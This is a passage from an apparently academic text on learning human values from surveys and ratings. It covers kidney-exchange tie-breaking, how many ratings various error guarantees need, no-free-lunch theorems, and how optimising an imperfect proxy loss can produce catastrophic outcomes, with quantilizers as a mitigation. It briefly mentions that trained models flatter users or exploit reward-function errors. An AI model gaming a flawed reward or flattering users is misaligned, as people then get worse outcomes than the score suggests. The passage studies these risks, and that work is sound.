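Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from choosing features to using the fitted scores, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and the researchers wanted to use people's judgements to choose between them.

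The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth with 18 and 5, and they kept only the first three attributes. They gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patients.

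Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 choices, giving each patient a separate score. In this model, the odds of choosing one patient over another are the first patient's score divided by the second's.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
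|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
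| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The additive assumption is fairly accurate here. The odds of being chosen are multiplied by 9 to 14 for being 30 instead of 70, by 6 to 10 for drinking rarely, and by about 3 to 4 for having no cancer, depending on the other two attributes. The logarithm of the score is therefore close to a weighted sum.

The first score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. They also did not ask survey participants whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. So the adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

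In simulations of five years of matching, the original algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The adapted one matched about the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the results, so the tie-breaking depended on how the profiles were ranked rather than on their exact scores.

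Participants compared all eight profiles, so this survey has no unrated region like the clinic's. A real exchange would have one, because its patients include people the profiles don't describe, such as 45-year-olds who have two drinks a day. Freedman and colleagues say that attributes would need more than two values in practice. They present their weights as a proof of concept and do not recommend adopting them, because the participants were online workers who may not represent the public, and because doctors, patients and donors were not involved.

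### Do values depend on few dimensions?

Determining *k* unrestricted weights in a weighted sum takes at least *k* answers. With 1,000 features and 150 answers, infinitely many weighted sums fit the answers perfectly, and their predictions for an unrated behaviour can differ as much as those of the clinic's two functions.

The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that learning human values is feasible only if they depend on few dimensions, and that they do, because evolution could influence motivation only through a small number of narrow channels in the brain. Its calculation uses Abbeel and Ng's formula for learning from demonstrations of good behaviour, in which going from 1,000 dimensions to 10 reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 200. However, the essay treats this number as necessary when the formula shows only that it is sufficient,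 so fewer demonstrations might be enough.

Cao and Bayati support the more modest claim that having few dimensions helps. Their method first uses ordinary labelled data to identify the features that matter, then uses adaptive comparisons to refine their weights. If people's comparisons are always more accurate than guessing by some margin, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features that matter, however many features there were at the start. The proof assumes that people compare the weights themselves, which is impractical, so the paper also develops a version in which they compare predictions for actual cases.

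Readers of the essay disputed its premise. One pointed out that language models seem to represent how good or bad something is along one internal direction, or very few. Another replied that models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains the knowledge of elephants, or of goodness. The second reader also argued that simple motives can produce complicated values when a person learns from complicated experience.

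The essay proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions, but doesn't carry it out. If they do, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. The test could miss dimensions that rarely matter, such as whether the assistant cancelled an urgent treatment.

Even when a loss depends on few dimensions, designers also need to know something about its shape, or about which behaviours people regard as alike. The clinic's loss depends on only two numbers, but after six exact answers its value at (1, 1) could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

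### Judging similarity as people do

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner does better when its similarity judgments match people's. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar pairs of actions were. They also obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from a range of language models. A model's *representational alignment* is the correlation between its similarity scores and people's.

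A simple learner, much like a Gaussian process, then used each model's similarity scores as its kernel. The learner chose repeatedly among 25 of the actions and received a slightly noisy version of the human rating each time. After 1,000 steps, it had to choose among the other 25 actions, for which it had received no ratings. Learners with more human-like kernels chose more moral actions in both phases. The similarities between rated and unrated actions mattered more than those among the rated actions, as the paper's mathematical analysis had predicted.

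The pattern held for ratings of honesty, fairness and several other qualities, but not for ratings of difficulty. A more human-like kernel gave no significant advantage in predicting the difficulty of unrated actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in the action's description, and the human kernel was not the best for learning it. Human-like similarity therefore seems to help with learning human judgements in particular.

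Language models with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways, which could explain the result of the comparison between models. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which they deliberately corrupted the kernel. Performance fell as they did so, and when the corruption was severe, the learner did worse than one that used no similarities. But they had computed the uncorrupted kernel from the moral scores themselves, which made it ideal for the task. The human data come from English-speaking internet users in the United States and cover a narrow set of actions.

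For the clinic, the important similarities are those between (1, 1) and the six rated behaviours. Measured by the two shares, (1, 1) is closest to (0.5, 0.5), which has a rating of 0.40. Patients might instead say that waking up to an appointment at a strange clinic that already has their file is most like a breach of confidentiality. A kernel based on their judgements could then predict a high loss at (1, 1), if the questionnaire also asked them to rate such a breach.

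## How many answers are needed for which guarantee

The clinic's plane matches all six ratings and is still wrong by 0.9 at (1, 1). To know how far to trust an estimate, designers need a bound on its error. The number of ratings this takes depends mostly on what the bound covers. A few hundred are enough to bound the error in the mean loss of one finished assistant, but a bound that covers every behaviour can require more than eight billion.

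### The mean loss of one system

Suppose the clinic has a finished assistant and wants its mean loss over the requests it handles. It draws a case at random from the log, asks a randomly chosen patient to rate what the assistant did, and repeats this *n* times with a new patient each time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the mean of the *n* ratings is off by more than ε. That probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ, the risk of failure that the clinic accepts, gives

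n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and *n* is 738. Because the clinic is estimating only one number, the formula does not include the number of features. The clinic needs 738 ratings whether two shares or ten pages of text describe each behaviour.

The formula is cautious because it allows for any pattern of ratings, including one where half the patients answer 0 and half answer 1. The clinic's 250 ratings of ordinary cases had a mean of 0.45. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.086 either way, which is too wide to establish that the assistant meets the pass mark of 0.5. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual approximation would give a margin of about 0.025, and the assistant would pass.

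Both calculations are about the mean *rating*, so they don't cover systematic errors such as those from misleading descriptions. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the clinic sampled. It no longer holds if next year's requests are different, or if engineers retrain the assistant to score better, since optimisation can move the assistant towards behaviours that were rare in the sample.

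### A thousand candidates, or infinitely many

Suppose the designers have 1,000 candidate loss functions, such as planes, curved surfaces and Gaussian processes with different kernels, and want the one that best predicts patients' ratings. They can use each rating *y* of a behaviour *b* to test every candidate L̂ by computing the distance |L̂(*b*) − *y*|, which is between 0 and 1. For a candidate chosen in advance, 738 ratings are enough to estimate the mean distance to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error. But if each of the 1,000 candidates has that chance, as many as 50 of the estimates could be further off, and the candidate that appears best may be one whose mean distance was underestimated.

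The designers can correct for this by allowing each candidate only a thousandth of the total risk of failure. With *N* candidates, they need

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

| Largest error in the mean | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 530 | 876 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,120 | 3,501 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 52,984 | 87,522 |

The number of ratings needed grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, so adding candidates has little effect, but a fivefold improvement in precision takes 25 times as many ratings. Adding candidates requires few extra ratings only if each rating tests all of them. If the candidates were 1,000 assistants that act differently, the clinic would need separate ratings of each one's behaviour, more than two million in total.

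This guarantee is still about average error. If the clinic draws behaviours uniformly from the square, the plane's mean error relative to the true loss is 0.09, so the plane could do well in the comparison while being wrong by 0.9 in the corner.

The formula is no use when the list of candidates is infinite, as it is for weighted sums with arbitrary weights. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows which infinite lists still allow a guarantee when the estimate is used as a filter. In its setting, a system writes several responses to each request, and people mark every response as good or bad. A method then has to pick a good response to a new request.

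A finite number of answers is provably enough exactly when the class of candidate functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. This is the largest number of pairs of responses such that, whichever response in each pair one declares good and the other bad, some function in the class agrees with all of those verdicts. If there is no largest number, any finite number of answers can leave other pairs completely undecided.

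The method learns to pick the good response in a mixed pair (one good, one bad), then runs a tournament among the responses to a new request. Suppose it judges every mixed pair correctly and there are *B* bad responses. Each good response beats all *B* of them, while a bad response can beat at most the other *B* − 1, so a good response wins. If half of the system's responses are good and the method is allowed to fail on 5% of requests, eight responses per request are enough. The number of rated requests needed grows roughly in proportion to the alignment dimension, but the formula contains an unspecified constant, so the clinic could not use it to calculate that number.

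Filtering can require much less information than estimating every loss. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, each request has one response that every candidate function accepts and another on which the functions disagree without any pattern. No finite sample of ratings shows whether the second response is good for an unrated request. The method can still succeed without ratings by picking the first response whenever the system offers it. Similarly, if everyone accepts an assistant that offers a choice of times, the clinic doesn't need to know how bad the alternatives are. The theorem assumes that the answers contain no errors and that the class contains the true function. The second assumption would fail for designers who considered only planes.

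### Rare disasters

The mean can be low even when there are rare disasters, so the clinic might want to bound their frequency separately. Suppose it defines a disaster as any case that patients would rate above 0.8, then draws 300 cases at random and finds no disasters. If disasters made up a share *p* of all cases, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The clinic can therefore rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* random draws without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate.

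The bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, which rules out only rates above 7%. But a rate of 1% would still mean about 1,000 disasters in the log of 100,000 cases. Bounding the rate at one in a thousand takes about 3,000 draws without a disaster, as with the cancelled treatments, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. If raters recognise only half of the disasters they see, each bound on the rate doubles.

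The result also doesn't show which behaviours are disastrous. An assistant could cancel every chemotherapy appointment and still be likely to pass if such appointments were rare enough. The clinic would have to search the log for such a pattern, as it did to build its hazard stratum.

### A guarantee for every behaviour

A worst-case guarantee has to cover behaviours that nobody has rated, so it requires a limit on how fast the loss can change. Suppose the losses of two behaviours never differ by more than *M* times the largest difference between them in any one feature. In the clinic, *M* is 3, because raising both shares by 0.01 near (1, 1) raises the true loss by about 0.03, and the loss changes no faster anywhere else in the square.

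The designers divide the square into small cells, ask patients about the behaviour at the centre of each cell, and use that rating as the estimate for the whole cell. If a cell has sides of 2ε/*M*, no behaviour in it differs from the centre by more than ε/*M* in either share, so the estimate is wrong by at most ε. With *k* features, each running from 0 to 1, the number of cells is

(M / 2ε)ᵏ.

For an error of at most 0.1, the clinic would need 15 values of each share, or 15² = 225 ratings, but it has only six. With a limit of 3, a rating of 0.40 rules out a loss of 1 only for behaviours within 0.2 of the rated one. The behaviour (1, 1) is at least 0.5 from all six rated behaviours, so the ratings can't rule out a loss of 1 there.

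No arrangement of the questions can guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with fewer than 225 ratings. Each rating guarantees that error only within a square with sides of 1/15, so 224 ratings leave some behaviour uncovered. If every answer were 0.5, the loss of that behaviour could be more than 0.1 above or below 0.5, and any estimate would be off by more than 0.1 in one of those cases. Choosing each question after seeing the previous answers would not help, because the answers would all be the same.

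The calculation also assumes noiseless ratings. If the clinic instead allows 0.05 for the distance to the nearest rated behaviour and 0.05 for errors in the mean ratings, it needs 900 cells. To keep the errors in all 900 means within 0.05 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,099 answers per cell, or about 1.9 million in total. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal approximation reduces the total to roughly 230,000, still far more than a clinic could collect.

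### Why the number grows so fast

With ten features, the 225 cells become 15¹⁰, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹. Each new feature multiplies the number of cells by 15, because any of its values might change how people judge every combination of the others. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many ratings with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the growth with a salad bar. If a salad's taste were the sum of its ingredients' tastes, a customer could check 30 ingredients one by one and keep the good ones. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes can each taste excellent and be disgusting together. If any combination can have its own taste, the customer has to consider all 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, just over a billion, which would take about 34 years at one per second. The clinic's loss has the same structure, since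 patients like each of the assistant's two habits but hate the combination.

If each feature has a separate effect on the loss and these effects add up, the designers can vary one feature at a time while keeping the others at their middle value. They need 14 ratings per feature, plus one with every feature at its middle value.

| Features | Any loss with M = 3 | Sum of separate effects with M = 3 |
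|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 225 | 29 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 43 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 71 |
| 10 | about 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 141 |

The numbers in the table are for exact ratings and an estimation error of at most 0.1. An estimate for ten features adds up ten measured effects, including any rating errors in them, so each rating has to be more accurate if ratings contain errors. The saving also disappears if the assumption is wrong. The plane is a sum of separate effects, and more ratings along the edges *a* = 0 and *d* = 0 would not have shown that it was wrong.

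Assuming that only a few features matter is less restrictive. If only two of the ten affect the loss and the designers know which two, 225 ratings are enough. If they don't know, they can rate a grid for each of the 45 possible pairs, which takes at most 10,125 ratings and allows any interaction between the two features that matter.

Designers can reduce the number of behaviours instead of making assumptions about the loss. If the clinic allows the assistant only five settings for each of the two shares, there are 25 behaviours, and patients can rate them all. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) reaches the related conclusion, in a different mathematical setting, that no method can efficiently guarantee alignment over too many tasks or agents. It mentions passing a system's output through a narrower bottleneck that designers can control.

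### No free lunch

Without any assumption about the loss, ratings don't reduce the worst-case error for unrated behaviours. For any unrated behaviour, there are two possible loss functions that match every rating but give that behaviour values of 0 and 1. Any estimate must differ from one of these values by at least 0.5. Designers could guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without asking anyone, by estimating 0.5 for every behaviour.

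The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning extend this idea to average error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Each kind is either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, four combinations of verdicts remain possible for the other two. Whatever a method predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two, and neither right in one, so its average error is one half.

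The general statement applies to any finite set of behaviours, each either acceptable or unacceptable, of which people have rated some but not all. Every method that predicts the unrated labels from the rated ones has an error of exactly one half on the unrated behaviours, averaged with equal weight over all possible labellings of the whole set. A method that predicts the opposite of what similar behaviours suggest therefore does as well on average as one that follows them.

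This form of the theorem counts each prediction as right or wrong, and it need not hold for other measures of error. Suppose an unrated loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A guess of 0.5 is then off by 0.25 on average, and a guess of 0 by 0.5, so some methods do better than others. But the best guess is 0.5 whatever the ratings were, so the ratings still don't help.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every labelling the same weight. Doing so amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decides each label, in which case nobody can learn from experience. They think those who use the theorem to declare all methods equivalent should justify this assumption and have not done so.

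Despite the objection, a weaker result still holds: every method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, a method is given at most half of the possible cases. For some labelling, its expected error over all cases is at least one quarter, because it does no better than guessing on the half it wasn't given. Another method that happens to predict that labelling makes no errors. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a similar theorem in which the error is at least one tenth with probability at least one tenth.

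Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that also need no weights, for methods that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. If success means being right every time from some point on, any method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. The failures include sequences with no pattern at all, so the result doesn't show how often a method would fail on human judgements.

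### What could justify an assumption about the loss

The usual reply is that real problems have structure. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says that whether learning is possible "all depends on the underlying assumptions". *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this dependence, in which a method's accuracy on new cases depends on how well its expectations match the true distribution of functions, given the data.

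Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning the set of functions the user is willing to consider. Learning theory can justify a method relative to its model. With the 1,000 candidates and 2,120 ratings above, the candidate with the smallest mean distance from the ratings is at most 0.1 worse than the best on the list, with 95% confidence. Picking the candidate with the largest distance has no such justification. However, the guarantee doesn't show that the list contains a good candidate. The user has to justify that separately for each problem.

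Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a more general assumption, a universal bias towards problems with structure, meaning those whose data a short computer program can describe. This makes sense for human judgements, which are not random labels. But the clinic's plane has a shorter formula than its true loss, so after six ratings the bias would favour the plane. For the bias to help, the clinic would first have to ask a question whose rating the plane cannot explain.

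Designers can test some assumptions directly. To check a limit of *M* = 1, the clinic could ask patients about pairs of similar behaviours. If two behaviours differ by 0.1 in one share and their true losses differ by 0.3, then *M* is at least 3. Such tests can refute a limit but cannot confirm it, because the loss may be steeper elsewhere. Around the clinic's six rated behaviours, the true loss changes at a rate of at most 0.83, so careful tests there would support a limit of 1. The clinic would then use a grid of 25 ratings and expect errors of at most 0.1, but at (1, 1) the estimate would be off by 0.26.

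A limit of any size may be unrealistic if patients care about thresholds. Passing on 1% of a patient's details could be as bad as passing on all of them if that 1% is the diagnosis she wanted to keep secret. Designers could add a feature for whether a detail is confidential, but they would have to know that confidentiality matters.

Asking patients for their reasons can provide this knowledge with less effort than collecting more ratings. If several patients explain that they would accept either habit but not both together, the designers know that a model with separate effects is wrong before anyone has rated (1, 1). Doctors and privacy lawyers may also know of combinations that patients haven't considered. Both sources can give the designers grounds for choosing one model over another, but neither provides a mathematical guarantee.

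### How much information people can supply

Another group of results counts bits of information instead of ratings. A choice between two behaviours supplies at most one bit, and a rating on an 11-point scale at most about 3.5. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits a reward function must contain about people's preferences if a highly capable system is to optimise it safely. Their reward functions score outcomes instead of conduct. The lower bound is

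(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

Here *t* is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and *b* is slightly above the average value that the system would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face, and *p* is the largest of these chances. The bracket grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the function has to identify many safe ones.

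The bound is about 2.3 million bits when *t* = 0.5, *b* = 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, which requires at least that many pairwise choices. Marklund and colleagues think 1/*p* could plausibly be in the millions or billions for an AI agent that maintains a company's software.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. This is close to the coin-toss world of the no-free-lunch theorems, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation. In an extended version, outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. They argue that the number of bits would still be enormous if each group's outcomes were either all attainable or all unattainable. If attainability varied within groups, a capable system could reach some outcome in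 a large group far more often, and the bound could be much smaller. Neither version covers a loss that varies smoothly or depends on a few features, as preference losses might.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts from the limits of human judgement. A person has a target in mind, one of *N* equally likely possibilities, and gives an answer that contains at most *C* bits about it on average. Acting on the wrong target has a loss of at least *g*. Whatever method interprets the answer, its average loss is then at least

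g × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ N),

or zero if this is negative. With 1,024 targets, three bits per answer and *g* = 1, the average loss is at least 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

The number of training labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. The proof correctly applies Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, but the conclusion follows from how the problem is set up. The method sees one answer about a newly drawn target, so earlier labels concern other people's targets. In a questionnaire, all the answers concern the same loss. Three independent answers of three bits each could contain nine bits about it, and the lower bound would be 1 − (9 + 1)/10 = 0. The bound would then rule out nothing, although three answers might still not be enough.

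More answers to the same question would not help if all raters shared a false belief, such as that only doctors open the file. Cao's distinction between what people judge internally and what they express is useful here, but the paper's mathematics treats each answer as an independent judgement, with no error shared across raters.

Cao also derives an upper bound on the loss and argues that the same capacity *C* governs both bounds. The upper bound adds to the observed error a term that depends on how much the method has learned from its data. With the paper's own limit on that amount, the extra term is at least √(C/2), where *C* is in nats (about 1.44 bits each). At three bits per answer this is 1.02, and the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the method learned much less than the limit allows, or if answers contain very little information.

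The paper includes no experiments and does not measure the capacity of any real group of raters. It suggests that its limit may help explain why trained models flatter users or exploit errors in a reward function, but it does not test this against other explanations. To apply the lower bound, designers would have to estimate *C* and *N* for their own raters and show that the targets are as distinct as the theorem requires.

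## What happens when a system minimises the estimated loss

Suppose the clinic stops at six ratings, fits the plane, and has its engineers minimise the estimated loss. The plane is wrong by only 0.09 on average, but its lowest value is at (1, 1), so the engineers build the assistant with the worst true loss in the square, 1.0. Setting the two shares at random would have given a mean loss of 0.475. If the engineers had known the true loss, they could have reduced it to 0.375 with an assistant that makes every change without asking but passes on only a sixth of the details.

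An average error describes typical behaviours, but an optimiser looks for the behaviour with the lowest estimate. An estimate can be low because the behaviour is good or because the estimate is wrong, and a more thorough search finds more of both kinds. Suppose 1,000 assistants all have a true loss of 0.5, and their estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.18, but a clinic that buys that assistant will get a true loss of 0.5. The choice does the clinic no harm, because all the assistants are equally good. Minimising the plane's estimate does cause harm, because the plane's largest error is at the worst behaviour.

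### Optimisers and catastrophic proxies

In "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment", Cross and colleagues ask how bad the result can be when a proxy has passed an accuracy test. In their model, people have a value function *f*, which scores states of the world, and training gives an AI agent another function, *g*. The developers can't ensure that *g* equals *f*, only that it meets some similarity condition. They deploy any agent that meets the condition, and the agent then optimises the world for *g*.

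The paper defines an *optimiser* as a rule that takes a starting distribution over all states, the function *g*, and a number *k* for optimising power, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0, it returns the starting distribution. As *k* increases, the expected value of *g* never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where *g* is close to its highest value. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The usual training step in RLHF has the same form. Another optimiser moves all the probability straight to a single best state.

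A function *g* is *η-catastrophic* if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, eventually brings the expected value of *f* to η or below. If η is the lowest value that *f* can take, *g* is called *catastrophic*. The definition is demanding, so a function that does not meet it can still lead some optimisers to a terrible outcome.

In the railway example, people give the four settings of the junction values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the crash. The agent's function agrees on the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1.0. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of causing the crash and a 33% chance of each other setting. These starting probabilities are invented. The Boltzmann optimiser then gives these results:

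| Optimising power *k* | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.001 |

Observers who stopped at *k* = 10 would conclude that optimisation was helping, and on average it was.

Cross and colleagues prove a general result for worlds with finitely many states, where the condition limits the share of states on which *g* may differ from *f*. If people value some states more than others and none of them as perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the condition allows *g* to differ from *f* on even one state. This proxy is a copy of *f* with the value of a worst state changed to 1. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still be catastrophic.

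The more states people value as perfect, the more errors a proxy must make to be catastrophic. Suppose people value 100 of 1,000 states as perfect, and *f* takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all 100 perfect states, because otherwise an optimiser could settle on one of them. It must also overrate a worst state, so it is wrong about at least 101 states. Limiting the proxy to 100 disagreements therefore rules out catastrophe.

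### Narrow spikes

The paper's second theorem covers worlds described by continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms in a box. The value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The condition is that *g* and *f* differ by more than α with probability less than β, for states drawn from a sampling distribution that has a density. For any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy meets this condition.

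The proof builds such a function, *g*, from a copy of *f* by first trimming the highest and lowest values by at most α/2. It then adds a spike rising to exactly 1 at a worst state and a second spike falling to 0 at another state, so that *g* covers the full range. The spikes can be narrow enough that a random draw has a probability of less than β of landing in either. Since *g* is below 1 everywhere except at the chosen worst state, a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

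An estimate of the clinic's loss can have the same flaw, inverted. For example, an estimate could match the true loss everywhere except in a cone-shaped dip of radius 0.03 that reaches 0 at (1, 1). This estimate is exactly right on more than 99.9% of the square, far better than the plane, but minimising either one produces the same assistant.

The theorems show that such functions exist, but not that training is likely to find one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their construction as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that meet a strong condition to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. They suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, but the answer would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

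Limiting how fast the functions can change rules out the narrowest spikes. If neither the true loss nor the estimate changes faster than the limit *M* = 3, the difference between them changes at most at twice that limit. An error of 1 at (1, 1) would then mean errors of at least 0.5 throughout a square with sides of 1/12, about 0.7% of all behaviours. A test on randomly drawn behaviours could detect that.

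The protection weakens as the number of features grows. With ten features, the corresponding region is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of all behaviours, too small for any realistic random test to reach. Wider regions can be dangerous too. The corner where all ten features exceed one half makes up less than a thousandth of the space, so an estimate could be wrong throughout that corner and still be right for 99.9% of behaviours.

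### Missing attributes and wrong trade-offs

A questionnaire can also produce a bad proxy by leaving out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A robot is given a function to maximise that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could take resources from it and score better.

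Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the scores for these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose no score can be negative, and the system starts with invented scores of 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and it would be 20 if all four scores reached 5. Full optimisation ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the others, a total of about 14.1, which is below the starting total.

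A second theorem shows that the damage can be arbitrarily large if any unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and the attainable states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. The worst rating on the clinic's scale is 1, so damage measured on it cannot be unlimited, but an outcome could still get that rating.

Including every attribute doesn't remove the problem. Neth (2026) pointed out that a proxy might depend on everything people care about and still be too simple, so Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. They prove that some proxy of this kind is η-catastrophic exactly when people give a value of η or less to some point on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy rises with both the number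 of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies of this kind, the plan that scores best is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

How much a wrong trade-off rate between attributes matters depends on which combinations are attainable. Suppose people value a state with attributes *a* and *b* at 2*a* + *b*, and the proxy is *a* + 2*b*. If the attainable states are those with *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1, maximising the proxy leads to a state worth 1.79 to people, against a possible 2.24. If the constraint is instead *a* + *b* ≤ 1, maximising the proxy reduces *a* to its minimum of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, against a possible 2. On that straight frontier, even a proxy of *a* + 1.01*b* would lead to the same state.

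Leaving out an attribute is the more serious mistake in these models, because optimising any incomplete proxy lowers the missing attribute. When the proxy includes every attribute, only some rates of exchange lead to a very bad point, and optimisation at least approaches the frontier. Both models assume that more of each attribute is always better, but this is untrue of the clinic's shares *a* and *d*. If the clinic described its assistants by convenience and privacy instead, patients would presumably always want more of each. The error from using the plane would then be to give up nearly all privacy for a little more convenience.

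Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals, taking into account how the robot has allocated resources so far. They show that this can in theory produce gains, even if the robot acts as unhelpfully as the current proxy allows.

### Limiting how far the system can move

Designers can limit the damage without knowing where the estimate is wrong, if they limit how far optimisation changes the frequency of each behaviour. Let *p*(*b*) be the probability of behaviour *b* under the sampling distribution, and π(*b*) its probability in the finished system. If π(*b*) is at most *C* times *p*(*b*) for every behaviour, then

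Σ π(*b*) |L̂(*b*) − L(*b*)| ≤ C × Σ p(*b*) |L̂(*b*) − L(*b*)|.

The left side is the mean error over what the system does, and the sum on the right is the mean error over the sampling distribution. Each term on the left is at most *C* times the matching term on the right, so the first mean is at most *C* times the second. Designers can therefore turn a bound on the mean error over the sampling distribution into a bound for an optimised system by multiplying it by *C*, which they can calculate.

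The simplest way to enforce the limit is to keep the fraction *q* of behaviours with the lowest estimated loss and choose among them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Each remaining behaviour becomes 1/*q* times as likely, so *C* = 1/*q*. Cross and colleagues recommend research on systems of this kind, which Jessica Taylor named *quantilizers* in 2016.

The next table shows the method applied to the clinic's plane. The sampling distribution is uniform over the square, and the upper bound is the mean estimated loss plus 0.09 × *C*.

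| Fraction *q* kept | *C* | Mean estimated loss | Upper bound on the mean true loss | Actual mean true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 1 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.475 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.338 | 0.466 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.465 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.241 | 0.601 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.189 | 1 | 0.652 |
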